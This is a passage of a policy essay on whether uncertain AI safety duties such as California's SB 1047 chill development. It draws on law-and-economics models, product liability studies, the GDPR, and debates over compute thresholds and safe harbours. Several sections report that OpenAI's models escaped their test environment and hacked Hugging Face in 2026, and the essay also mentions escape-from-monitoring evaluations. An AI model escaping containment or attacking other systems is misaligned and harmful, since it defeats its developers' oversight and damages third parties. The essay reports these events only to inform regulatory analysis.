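The left side is what the developer saves by being less likely to have to pay for the remaining harm. The right side is the part of the prevented harm that it would not have expected to pay for. If the inequality is reversed, the developer takes too little care. Calfee and Craswell show that a court's mistakes need not cancel out, even if it is as likely to demand too much care as too little.

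In the model, one remedy is to halve damages in the steep case and double them in the flat case, which makes $20 million the developer's cheapest choice in both. Economists had often advised raising penalties to make up for offenders who escape, but this can make companies that are already too cautious even more so.

Another remedy is to charge the developer only for the extra harm that its breach caused. In a simple version, a liable developer pays only for expected harm above the $45 million that would remain if it took the best level of care. In the steep case, the developer's cheapest option is then to spend $20 million instead of $30 million, because it no longer pays for harm that would have happened anyway if it narrowly misses the standard. In the flat case, the remedy brings no improvement, and the developer still spends $10 million. In Calfee and Craswell's full model, this measure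 of damages eliminates excessive care but not carelessness.

SB 1047 set the same maximum penalty for a developer that narrowly missed the standard as for one that ignored it. Judges could have imposed less than the maximum, but developers had a reason to take excessive care if they doubted that judges would do so.

Nobody has measured how the chance of liability changes with a frontier developer's care. For catastrophes, it probably changes fairly sharply, because investigators would study the disaster closely and the court could compare the developer's published protocol with its competitors'. For ordinary harms, care may make less difference. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank details a criminal steals with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved. Such a victim would not know to sue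 the developer, so even a very careless developer would face little risk of liability.

### Models that developers never release

The chilling claim is mainly about whether developers release models at all, and on this question the example supports the opponents more consistently. The developer pays $20 million under a clear duty. Under an uncertain one, it expects to pay $34 million in the steep case and $25 million in the flat case. If it expects to earn $22 million from a release before these costs, it will go ahead under the clear duty but abandon the release in either uncertain case. In the flat case, uncertainty reduces both the number of releases and the care taken with those that go ahead.

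Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a little more legal uncertainty directly reduces a company's profit by raising the chance that a regulator will find fault with it. The company may also take slightly more or less care in response, but this adjustment hardly changes its profit. In their view, this is why large, well-advised companies ask agencies for clearer rules, and will even accept less favourable rules to get that clarity.

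Society can be better off when a developer abandons a release. At the best level of care, the release in the example still causes $45 million of expected harm, which a developer that has met a clear duty does not pay for. The harm and the care together cost society $65 million. If the developer earns $22 million, the release is worthwhile only if other people gain more than $43 million, which they easily might from a useful general-purpose model. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability can discourage valuable AI because developers keep only part of the benefits their models create. They think strict liability is more likely to do this than negligence.

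Uncertainty can also cause delay without raising the expected cost of compliance. A developer that expects official guidance next year may wait for it, especially if a mistake would be hard to undo, as with published weights. SB 1047 gave developers a reason to wait, because penalties could apply for a year before the first guidance was due. A developer would have had to weigh the value of waiting against the risk that a competitor would release first. Waiting for case law would have made less sense, since courts can't rule on a release before it happens.

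The developers who go ahead despite an uncertain duty may also be those who most underestimate the risks. If five companies have equally dangerous models but disagree about how a court would judge them, the most worried company holds back and the one that most underestimates its model's dangers releases first. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. They use this to argue for regulation requiring every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to take certain precautions, however safe it thinks its model is.

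### Harm greater than the developer's assets

The analysis so far assumes that the developer can pay for any harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined defendants who are "judgment proof", meaning that they cannot pay a judgment in full. A person with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000, because that is all a court can take.

Suppose the $100 million of expected harm in the example is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, and care makes the catastrophe less likely. A developer with $10 billion can pay for only a tenth of the harm, so its expected payment if it takes no care is $10 million. Complying would cost $20 million, so it takes no care, even though the duty is perfectly clear.

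A developer with $50 billion complies under a negligence rule. Taking no care would cost it $50 million in expected payments, and spending $10 million on care would bring its total cost to $40 million. Under strict liability, the same developer would spend only $10 million on care, because spending $20 million would raise its total cost to $42.5 million. This illustrates Shavell's finding that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A company that takes proper care avoids negligence liability altogether, so it may comply even if it could not pay for the whole harm.

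The largest AI developers have more to lose than they did in 2024. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. But that valuation is not cash, and it would fall quickly if the company's model had helped to start an epidemic. A bad enough pandemic could also do more than $1.3 trillion of damage.

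A company cannot lose more than everything it owns, so the chilling argument is weaker for the worst catastrophes. Fear of an uncertain duty should affect a developer most when paying for the harm would hurt it badly but still be possible.

Shavell considered several remedies, including compulsory insurance and direct safety regulation. Insurance makes a company bear the cost of larger harms through its premiums, but it improves care only if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes. In his example, a utility worth $200 million must buy $1 billion of coverage for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may neglect training, because the insurer will pay for an accident. An AI developer's insurer would have similar trouble judging whether a team had tested a model thoroughly or only for a long time.

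Weil wanted developers of potentially hazardous systems to be required to carry insurance, with more cover for greater hazards. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents, based on the uninsurable catastrophe the developer had risked. The developer would then pay for some of that risk while it still had money. SB 1047's duties before release were a form of direct regulation, which does not depend on what a company could pay after a disaster. As Shavell noted, the weakness of direct regulation is that the authority has to know which precautions to require.

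### Product liability and medical implants

Economists have little evidence on how liability affects innovation. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) identifies only two earlier empirical studies in economics and management, one of them also by Galasso and Luo. The other, by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore in 1993, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. It measured firms' exposure to lawsuits over defective products by their spending on liability insurance. Firms with more exposure generally spent more of their revenue on research and development. At the average level of exposure, liability raised this spending by about 15 per cent. The effect was negative only for firms with very high liability costs.

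The comparison was between different firms at one time, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. It also does not separate the effect of vagueness from that of cost, since a manufacturer might pay a high premium either because courts are unpredictable or because they regularly award large sums.

In an earlier study, from 2017, Galasso and Luo looked at American states that had made it harder to sue doctors. Patenting of medical devices fell in these states, whereas it should have risen if liability chills innovation. The reason may be that doctors who feared lawsuits less had less reason to buy safer equipment. This study does not isolate the effect of vagueness either, because the reforms reduced doctors' exposure to liability in general.

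Medical implants provide the best evidence of a chill. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Breast implant patients also sued silicone suppliers. Other suppliers feared being sued and stopped selling materials to implant makers of every kind.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures would not drive the result. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. It also fell among American firms relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. This makes a drop in patient demand a less likely explanation.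 Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the benefit of fewer product failures.

In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover four or five years later. The recovery doesn't show that uncertainty caused the decline, because Congress removed the suppliers' liability as well as their uncertainty about it. A supplier certain it would have to pay for every failed implant might also have left the market.

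The study is useful for AI mainly because the suppliers that withdrew sold general-purpose materials to many industries and earned little from implants, so abandoning implant makers cost them almost nothing. Polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont. The developer of a free open-weight model is in a similar position if it earns nothing from the riskiest uses but might have to pay for the harm they cause. Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence as a field where suppliers could withdraw in the same way, particularly if small firms go bankrupt and leave large suppliers to face the lawsuits.

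### Apps and the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, contains detailed requirements and broad standards. It allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as sharply as the total, which suggests that the missing apps included some that would probably have been widely installed.

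These effects are very large, but the study has no good comparison group. The GDPR protects people in Europe wherever the developer is based, which made it hard to find apps that the law did not affect.

The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Asked about the challenges of compliance, 85 per cent mentioned administrative burdens, 48 per cent additional costs and 36 per cent a lack of knowledge about the regulation's details. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. A respondent who had withdrawn several small apps blamed the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation".

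That respondent made the same complaint as opponents of SB 1047, but the study as a whole does not separate the effects of vagueness from those of cost. Even the 36 per cent figure is ambiguous, because developers may not know the details of a law that is clearly written. App developers are also often small, whereas SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, whose developers can afford a lawyer to read the statute.

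### Meta's withheld models

In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a multimodal version of its Llama model from the European Union, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The model would work with images, audio and video as well as text. Meta planned to release it elsewhere under an open licence, so European companies would be unable to use a model that others could use for free.

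The dispute was over whether the GDPR allowed Meta to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, not over the EU's AI Act or any duty to prevent catastrophes. Of these cases, it comes closest to isolating the effect of uncertainty, because Meta planned to release the same model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical data protection law. A Meta representative said that EU regulators were taking much longer to interpret the law than regulators elsewhere. If the rules were the same and only their predictability differed, then unpredictability kept the model out of the EU.

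But there were other differences besides predictability. In June, regulators had ordered Meta to pause training on European data, and they later sent it dozens of questions. Meta was responding partly to an actual order, which burdens a company even when its meaning is clear. The explanation also came from Meta itself, during a dispute in which withholding a popular product put pressure on the regulators.

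The episode does not show that open-weight models are affected most. Meta still planned to release a larger text-only Llama model in Europe, and The Decoder's *Meta's future open source AI models won't launch in the EU* notes that Meta's own AI assistant would not launch in the EU at first either.

A year later, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes its head of global affairs, who complained that the code created "legal uncertainties" and that its measures went far beyond the AI Act. The first objection is to vagueness and the second is to strictness, and we can't tell from the refusal which mattered more. Declining to sign also didn't involve withholding a model.

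### Frontier AI since January 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but we cannot use it to test the prediction about SB 1047 directly, because it requires transparency rather than reasonable care. Even if SB 53 did not chill development, a duty of care might have. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators gave up liability provisions to get the law passed. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it.

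With that caution, there is little sign of a chill. The Carnegie report describes striking advances in AI, from mathematics to coding, in the year after the law passed. *AI and California's Future* (SVLG, 2026), a report from a Silicon Valley industry group, says the San Francisco Bay Area attracted more than three-quarters of American investment in AI, or $122 billion, in 2025, before the law took effect. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI companies took 82.7 per cent of the $515.8 billion invested in American venture capital deals in the first three quarters of 2026. The 2026 figure covers the whole country, so it would not reveal a modest shift of money from California to other states. In a boom this large, investment could also have grown even if the law had discouraged some of it.

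SVLG counts about 73,500 tech layoffs in California in 2025, or 43 per cent of the national total. These came before SB 53 took effect, so they do not settle whether uncertain duties chill development.

*State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025) reported that tech companies threatened that year to leave California unless its politicians abandoned restrictive AI rules. Some politicians weakened or dropped their bills, which activists took as a sign that the threat had worked. If it had, the companies had no need to leave, so the absence of departures does not prove that they were bluffing. But it does mean that the evidence consists of what companies said they would do.

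Since then, two of the largest developers have asked California for more regulation. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law after its models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Two months later, Anthropic told Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). These requests suggest that neither company saw regulation itself as a reason to leave. But they do not show that either would welcome a vague duty, and both companies can afford compliance costs that a smaller rival might not be able to afford.

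There seems to be no well-known case of an American developer withholding a frontier model because it could not tell what a safety duty required. Some cases may have gone unreported, since companies rarely disclose decisions not to launch a product or the legal advice behind them. Still, developers have owed an uncertain duty of care under ordinary negligence law throughout the AI boom, and they built frontier models anyway. This counts against the prediction that any uncertain duty would drive the industry away. It does not settle whether SB 1047 would have delayed some releases, because the bill would have added a public enforcer and large penalties.

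### Whether liability produces safer products

Supporters of liability reply that it changes what companies invent more than how much they invent. Weil argues that if a model creates more value than harm, its developer should be able to pay for the harm and still make a profit. On this view, liability mostly stops projects that were profitable only because somebody else bore the risk. But a developer cannot charge for all the good its model does. If a free model helps a university discover a drug, the developer may earn nothing from the discovery but still have to pay when another user causes harm.

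Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied 45 leading medical device companies between 1995 and 2020. When patients brought mass lawsuits over a type of device, the companies they sued became about 40 per cent less likely to seek approval for new products of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and the number of new products recovered soon after it ended. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the companies' patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also less likely to be associated with deaths and injuries than those introduced before.

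This is good evidence that liability can steer companies towards safety, though with some loss of new products. It does not isolate the effect of vagueness. The paper suggests that companies may hold back while they wait to learn what new safety standards will emerge from a case, but also because lawsuits are expensive and distract managers. Lawyers sometimes advise against redesigning a product during a case, because patients may use the change as evidence that the original was defective. An AI developer given the same advice might hesitate to add an obvious safeguard while being sued over its absence.

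Unlike frontier developers in 2024, the device makers could also find out whether a new design was safer, because doctors and regulators could count the patients a device had injured. Liability encourages a developer to improve safety only if the developer can identify precautions that make harm less likely and expects a court to give it credit for them. Otherwise it may spend money on precautions that look good in court, or avoid running a test whose results could be used against it.

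## Fixed rules, box-ticking and mixed designs

A legislature could remove most of this uncertainty by writing the precautions into the law. For example, it could require ten weeks of testing before release and a named set of tests for weapons knowledge. Whether a developer had complied would then depend only on whether it had done everything on the list.

### For and against a checklist

Developers can predict what a checklist requires, which resolves most complaints about fair notice. A checklist is also cheap to apply, because an inspector can count weeks of testing without hiring experts to judge its quality. And it treats developers equally, since two companies that ran the same tests get the same result regardless of which judge hears the case or what the Attorney General thinks of them.

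But ten weeks would be wasteful for a model that barely differs from its predecessor, and might be too short for one with abilities nobody has seen before. Simple rules usually restrict some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, which lawyers call being over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

Fixed rules also go out of date. A list of rules written in early 2024 would probably have focused on what chatbots tell their users. By August 2026, OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. A list focused on chatbot answers would not have required a developer to secure its test environment, but a duty of reasonable care would have required this as soon as a careful developer could foresee the danger.

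A developer can also comply with a rule without serving its purpose. If the law names the tests, a developer can train its model to refuse the exact questions they contain, and the model will pass without becoming much safer. A developer that has met every listed requirement has less reason to investigate a worrying result that the list does not mention.

### When a rule is worth writing

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between them largely as a question of when to do the work of deciding what the law requires. A legislature that writes a rule studies the problem and settles the answer in advance. If it writes a standard, it does little of that work at the start, and developers, lawyers and courts have to work out the answer each time they need it.

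Suppose a safety rule costs $10 million to write, mostly for research, and $100,000 each time a developer or court uses it. A standard costs $1 million to write but $1 million per use, because each use requires experts. After ten uses, each has cost $11 million in total, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

A rule that goes out of date may never reach ten uses. If developers and courts use the law five times a year, the costs in millions of dollars are:

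| Life of the rule | Uses | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 10.5 | **6** |
| Two years | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Four years | 20 | **12** | 21 |

If the legislature has to replace the rule every year, four years of rules cost $42 million, twice as much as the standard. The standard doesn't have to be replaced, because what counts as reasonable changes with the facts.

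Frontier AI has few developers and changes fast, and both facts favour a standard. But if five companies would each pay experts to answer the same question about testing, an agency could save money by answering it once.

Precedent can make a standard cheaper. Suppose a court decision after the fifth use settles what the standard requires, and each later use costs only $0.1 million. Twenty uses of the standard then cost $7.5 million, which is less than the $12 million for the rule. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, discusses precedent as part of the choice between rules and standards. But precedents come from lawsuits, and a law against catastrophes may produce hardly any, so its users would keep paying the full price.

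Kaplow also separated the timing of a law from its level of detail. "Test for ten weeks" is a simple rule, but a legislature could write a detailed one that varies the period with the model's abilities, its similarity to earlier models and the form of its release. Such a rule would fit more cases but take more work to write. A court can also apply a standard crudely, by looking at only one fact. Laws therefore fit cases poorly more because they are simple than because they are rules.

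The model assumes that a legislature can find the right answer in advance if it devotes enough resources. As Anthropic had argued, that was doubtful for AI safety testing in 2024 because the necessary research did not exist.

### How the 10^26 threshold aged

SB 1047's computing threshold was a fixed rule that later events have tested. Wiener set it to cover the generation of models after those of early 2024, and assumed that the most capable models would also be the largest.

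In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them had set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less". A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may still have used more than 10^26.

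If SB 1047 had become law, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would therefore have fallen outside its safety duties, however capable they were. Anthropic would still have owed those duties for any model above the threshold and for altered copies of it. But developers often make a smaller model by training it on a larger one's answers, and the bill would not have treated the smaller model as a copy. Anthropic could have released such a model without the safety protocol or audit that the bill required for covered models, though ordinary negligence law would still have applied.

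The California Legislature foresaw part of this problem, but the Government Operations Agency would not have started resetting the operation threshold each year until 2027, after Anthropic had released these models. Under the whistleblower provisions, though, an employee of a covered developer could have reported a dangerous model to the Attorney General even if it was below the threshold.

The agency could not change the $100 million cost floor. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip in 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training runs typically achieve about 40 per cent of that. A run of 10^25 operations would therefore take about 7 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $14 million. Even if the agency had lowered the operation threshold to 10^25, a model trained with that many operations would still have been exempt because it cost too little. As computing got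 cheaper, the floor would have exempted larger training runs.

Newsom's veto message warned that smaller models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expected this change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he thought it trained its models more efficiently than its rivals.

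A lower threshold covers more harmless models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the rule would reach developers of much less capable systems and that small firms would find the costs harder to absorb. Any single threshold will exempt some dangerous models or cover some harmless ones, and the two sides disagree about which mistake is worse.

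A legislature can easily revise a threshold by changing a number, but choosing the number is harder. Developers usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, so legislators often have to guess which models a threshold will cover.

### Consistency in nursing homes

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, used Australian nursing homes to test whether inspectors apply precise rules more consistently than vague standards. In 1987, after a series of scandals, the Australian government had introduced 31 broad standards negotiated with the industry, unions and consumer groups. One called for a "homelike environment" and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. The researchers at first agreed with critics that nobody could rate such things reliably, and the government's own lawyers doubted that the standards were enforceable.

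The study covered about 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A senior nurse assessed each home during the same visit as the government's team of two or three inspectors, without discussing the standards with them. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The reliability of the total scores was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 per cent of homes, and in 94 per cent after they compared notes.

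Chance does not explain the result. Two raters will often agree by chance if nearly every home passes, but on 12 of the 31 standards fewer than half of the homes passed. The raters disagreed as often because they had collected different information as because they had read the standard differently.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that American inspectors, who worked with hundreds of detailed rules, gave much less consistent ratings than Australian inspectors. They also observed 44 inspections in the United States and 59 in Australia. They argued that making each part of the law more precise can make the whole less reliable. No inspector can check hundreds of rules in one visit, so each concentrates on familiar ones. Two inspectors might apply any single rule identically and still report different failings because they checked different rules.

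The Australian result has limits. The study compared raters within each state, and the researchers suspected that inspectors in different states were less consistent with each other. They also pointed out that consistent ratings can still be wrong, just as a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long gives the same wrong answer every time. And the standards may have worked because the government, the industry and residents' advocates trusted one another, whereas an AI developer that first met the Attorney General in a lawsuit would have no such relationship.

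Later events in Australia were less encouraging. In 2019 inspectors found that 45 of the 72 homes run by the health company Bupa failed health and safety standards (Sheehy 2019, *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*). Australia had replaced the 1987 scheme by then, so the failures are not direct evidence against it, but Bupa's homes had also been regularly inspected and certified.

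### Creative compliance

The British legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied companies that obeyed the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, which they called "creative compliance". In the 1980s, British law required a company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its group accounts. The law defined a subsidiary by precise tests, such as whether the parent owned more than half the shares or could appoint most of the directors. A company could therefore control a business that was not legally its subsidiary by owning exactly half the shares and appointing exactly half the directors, but giving its own directors extra votes. The business's debts then stayed out of the group accounts.

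Parliament later added broader tests, such as whether the parent had a "dominant influence". McBarnet and Whelan doubted that broad wording would solve the problem permanently, because companies that face a vague standard ask regulators for detailed guidance and can then comply creatively with it.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. A developer near SB 1047's threshold could have stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and improved the model in some way that used little computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested basing shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because later training had improved them. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone would similarly push developers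 towards more of this later training, which brings safety risks of its own. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, including whether it can escape monitoring, with the judgement of outside evaluators. Developers would find it harder to game this kind of assessment, but also harder to predict its result.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

British workplace safety law is the best evidence that a broad duty can work on a large scale. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens found that Britain had too much safety law, with nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations. It also found that people had come to think of safety as the inspectors' job. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to ensure their employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable".

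In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that a duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" requires an employer to take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The phrase is about as open as "reasonable care" and somewhat stricter, and breaching the duty is a crime. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

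Accidents at work killed 651 employees in Britain in 1974, and fewer than 150 workers a year in the early 2020s. The law does not account for the whole fall, because Britain also closed its coal mines and much of its heavy industry over the same period. But employers of every kind have been subject to the duty for half a century, so it is clearly possible to obey an open-ended safety duty.

Employers have had help that SB 1047 would not have given AI developers at the start. Specialist inspectors visit workplaces and explain what they expect, and decades of cases and official guidance cover common hazards. Employers also know a good deal about how people get hurt. For example, a factory owner deciding whether to fit a guard to a saw has plenty of evidence about unguarded saws.

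### Leaky homes and a lost aircraft

New Zealand's experience with building standards was much worse. The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed local requirements with a national code that specified results. Walls and roofs had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage, but builders could choose how. They built thousands of homes with smooth plaster-like cladding over timber frames, often with no gap for trapped water to drain away. Water got in and the frames rotted. In 2009 the accounting firm PwC estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

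The loose standard was partly to blame. Councils and private certifiers had to decide whether unfamiliar designs would keep water out, and many lacked the knowledge to do so. Private certifiers also depended on builders for their fees. But the precise instructions failed too. The government had approved technical documents that builders could follow as one way of complying with the code. By the late 1990s these documents permitted untreated timber frames, which rot quickly when wet, so a builder could follow them exactly and still produce a house that rotted.

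A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Its writer can choose an argument that suits the system, so it should be the opposite of a checklist. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems had finished the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

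Charles Haddon-Cave's official review reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger it should have caught. The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting something everyone already knew. BAE left more than 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ signed off the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that safety cases had become a paperwork exercise. He wanted to keep them but make them shorter, and to have the people who operate an aircraft help write them.

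*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) calls this habit of going through the motions of regulation while losing sight of its purpose "ritualism". It can happen under a rule, for example if a law required pictures on the walls of nursing homes and a manager taped up pages from a magazine. It can also happen under a standard, as it did with the Nimrod's safety case, whose writers argued that the aircraft was safe without seriously asking whether it was.

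Box-ticking can occur under both fixed rules and a general duty of care. Supporters of SB 1047 were right that a checklist encourages it, but a general duty would not have prevented it. A developer could respond to "reasonable care" with a long, well-written protocol that nobody on the testing team reads. In New Zealand and in the Nimrod case, the people responsible for checking the work lacked the knowledge, independence or will to do so. An AI law needs capable checkers under either approach.

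### A general duty with self-written rules

Legislatures rarely use either form alone. A UK government paper comparing rules with goal-based regulation found that regulators usually combine the two, for example by adding guidelines or safe harbours to a broad goal. It also found little systematic evidence on which works better, so the case for any particular combination rests mainly on argument and examples like these.

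SB 1047 combined a general duty with checkable rules that each developer wrote into its own protocol. The developer had to implement the protocol "as written", review it every year in light of the model's abilities and industry best practice, and publish any important change within 30 days.

If a developer promised in its protocol to do 200 hours of expert testing for biological weapons risks, an auditor could check the logs, and the developer would know before release whether it had kept its promise. It would be much less certain whether it had met the law, because a court could still decide that 200 hours were too few and find the protocol inadequate.

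A protocol written by the developer is easier to keep up to date than a legislative checklist, because the developer can change it in weeks. But it discourages ambitious promises. A developer that promises 200 hours of testing and completes 150 has broken its protocol, while a competitor that promises 100 and completes 100 has not. The bill partly corrected this by having courts compare developers' protocols, but that works only if at least one developer sets a high standard. If all the protocols are weak, each will look normal.

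The yearly audits would not have given a developer legal protection either. An auditor would have had to report any breach it found, but a clean report would not have bound the Attorney General or a court. A developer could have used the report as evidence of care, and a jury might well have found it persuasive. The advantage of giving the report no more legal weight than this is that a developer could not have escaped liability because its auditor was careless.

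### Guidance that does not bind

An agency can publish non-binding guidance on how to meet a general duty. It can revise the guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and developers remain free to use a better method. But non-binding guidance gives developers less certainty than fixed rules do. Under SB 1047, whose guidance was non-binding, a court might have disagreed with a developer's reasons for rejecting the guidance, or found that following it was not enough to meet the duty.

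British safety law gives some guidance more weight. The regulator can issue an approved code of practice, with government consent. If prosecutors prove that an employer failed to follow a relevant part of the code, the court must find a breach unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Departing from the code is therefore risky, but an employer can still adopt a better method if it can defend that choice. A similar code for AI might have required tests after every major round of training, while allowing a developer to use another schedule if it could prove that schedule was as safe.

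A developer that wants to avoid trouble will probably follow the code even when it knows a better way. Guidance with this much legal weight also becomes outdated, just as a fixed rule does. If the agency does not revise it, developers may keep running tests that no longer provide useful information.

### Presumptions of reasonable care

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, required developers of certain high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act also created a rebuttable presumption that developers had used reasonable care if they had met its more specific requirements, such as giving their customers particular documents. A court would have to accept this as true unless the other side disproved it.

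SB 1047 had nothing like this for its safety duties. Its only presumption of compliance concerned notices telling employees about their whistleblower rights. A developer was presumed to have complied if it displayed the notice in every workplace and made sure that new and remote staff received it. A presumption is sensible here because developers already know how to post a notice.

A presumption of reasonable care may add little protection for a developer, because in an ordinary negligence case the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless. It would help more if the other side needed unusually strong evidence to overcome it, and it might encourage a judge to dismiss a weak case before trial. A claimant can still win by showing that the developer knew the listed measures were inadequate, so a presumption sacrifices less safety than full immunity does but gives developers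 less certainty.

### Safe harbours for certified developers

A safe harbour goes further and protects a party from liability, fully or partly, if it meets stated conditions. Ordinarily, a court can find that a careful person would have done more than a safety law required, but a full safe harbour stops the court from considering that question once the party has met the conditions.

A 2018 Ohio law gives a business that suffers a data breach a defence to certain lawsuits if it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The business still has to judge what reasonable conformity involves, so some of the vagueness remains, but it can compare its programme with the framework.

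California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, applied a similar idea to AI. The state would have approved and supervised private organisations, which would have certified developers that volunteered for review. Versions of the bill that year would have protected certified developers in lawsuits over injuries and property damage, at one stage by presuming that they had taken reasonable care. A developer could have learned before release, from people who understood the technology, whether it had taken enough care, which SB 1047 never offered.

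The developer would also have chosen and paid its own certifier. A strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one, and New Zealand's private building certifiers were in much the same position. The state could have withdrawn its approval from a lax certifier, but it would have needed its own experts to notice the problem. Certification applies to a model at a particular time, and developers update their models constantly. Extending a certificate to every later update would protect changes that nobody has reviewed, but the developer would soon lose its protection if the certificate covered none of them.

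The effect of a safe harbour depends heavily on its conditions, as the example developer from the discussion of uncertain duties shows. Spending $20 million on care was best for society, but uncertainty led the developer to spend $30 million in one case and $10 million in the other. If a safe harbour gives full protection to any developer that spends $20 million on the right precautions, the developer will do so in both cases, because this is cheaper than facing an uncertain court.

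If meeting the conditions costs only $10 million, the developer will stop there and take too little care. If it costs $30 million, the developer that faces little risk of liability will ignore the safe harbour and keep spending $10 million. A safe harbour therefore works well only if somebody can identify the right precautions in advance, and a legislature would need the same knowledge to write a good checklist.

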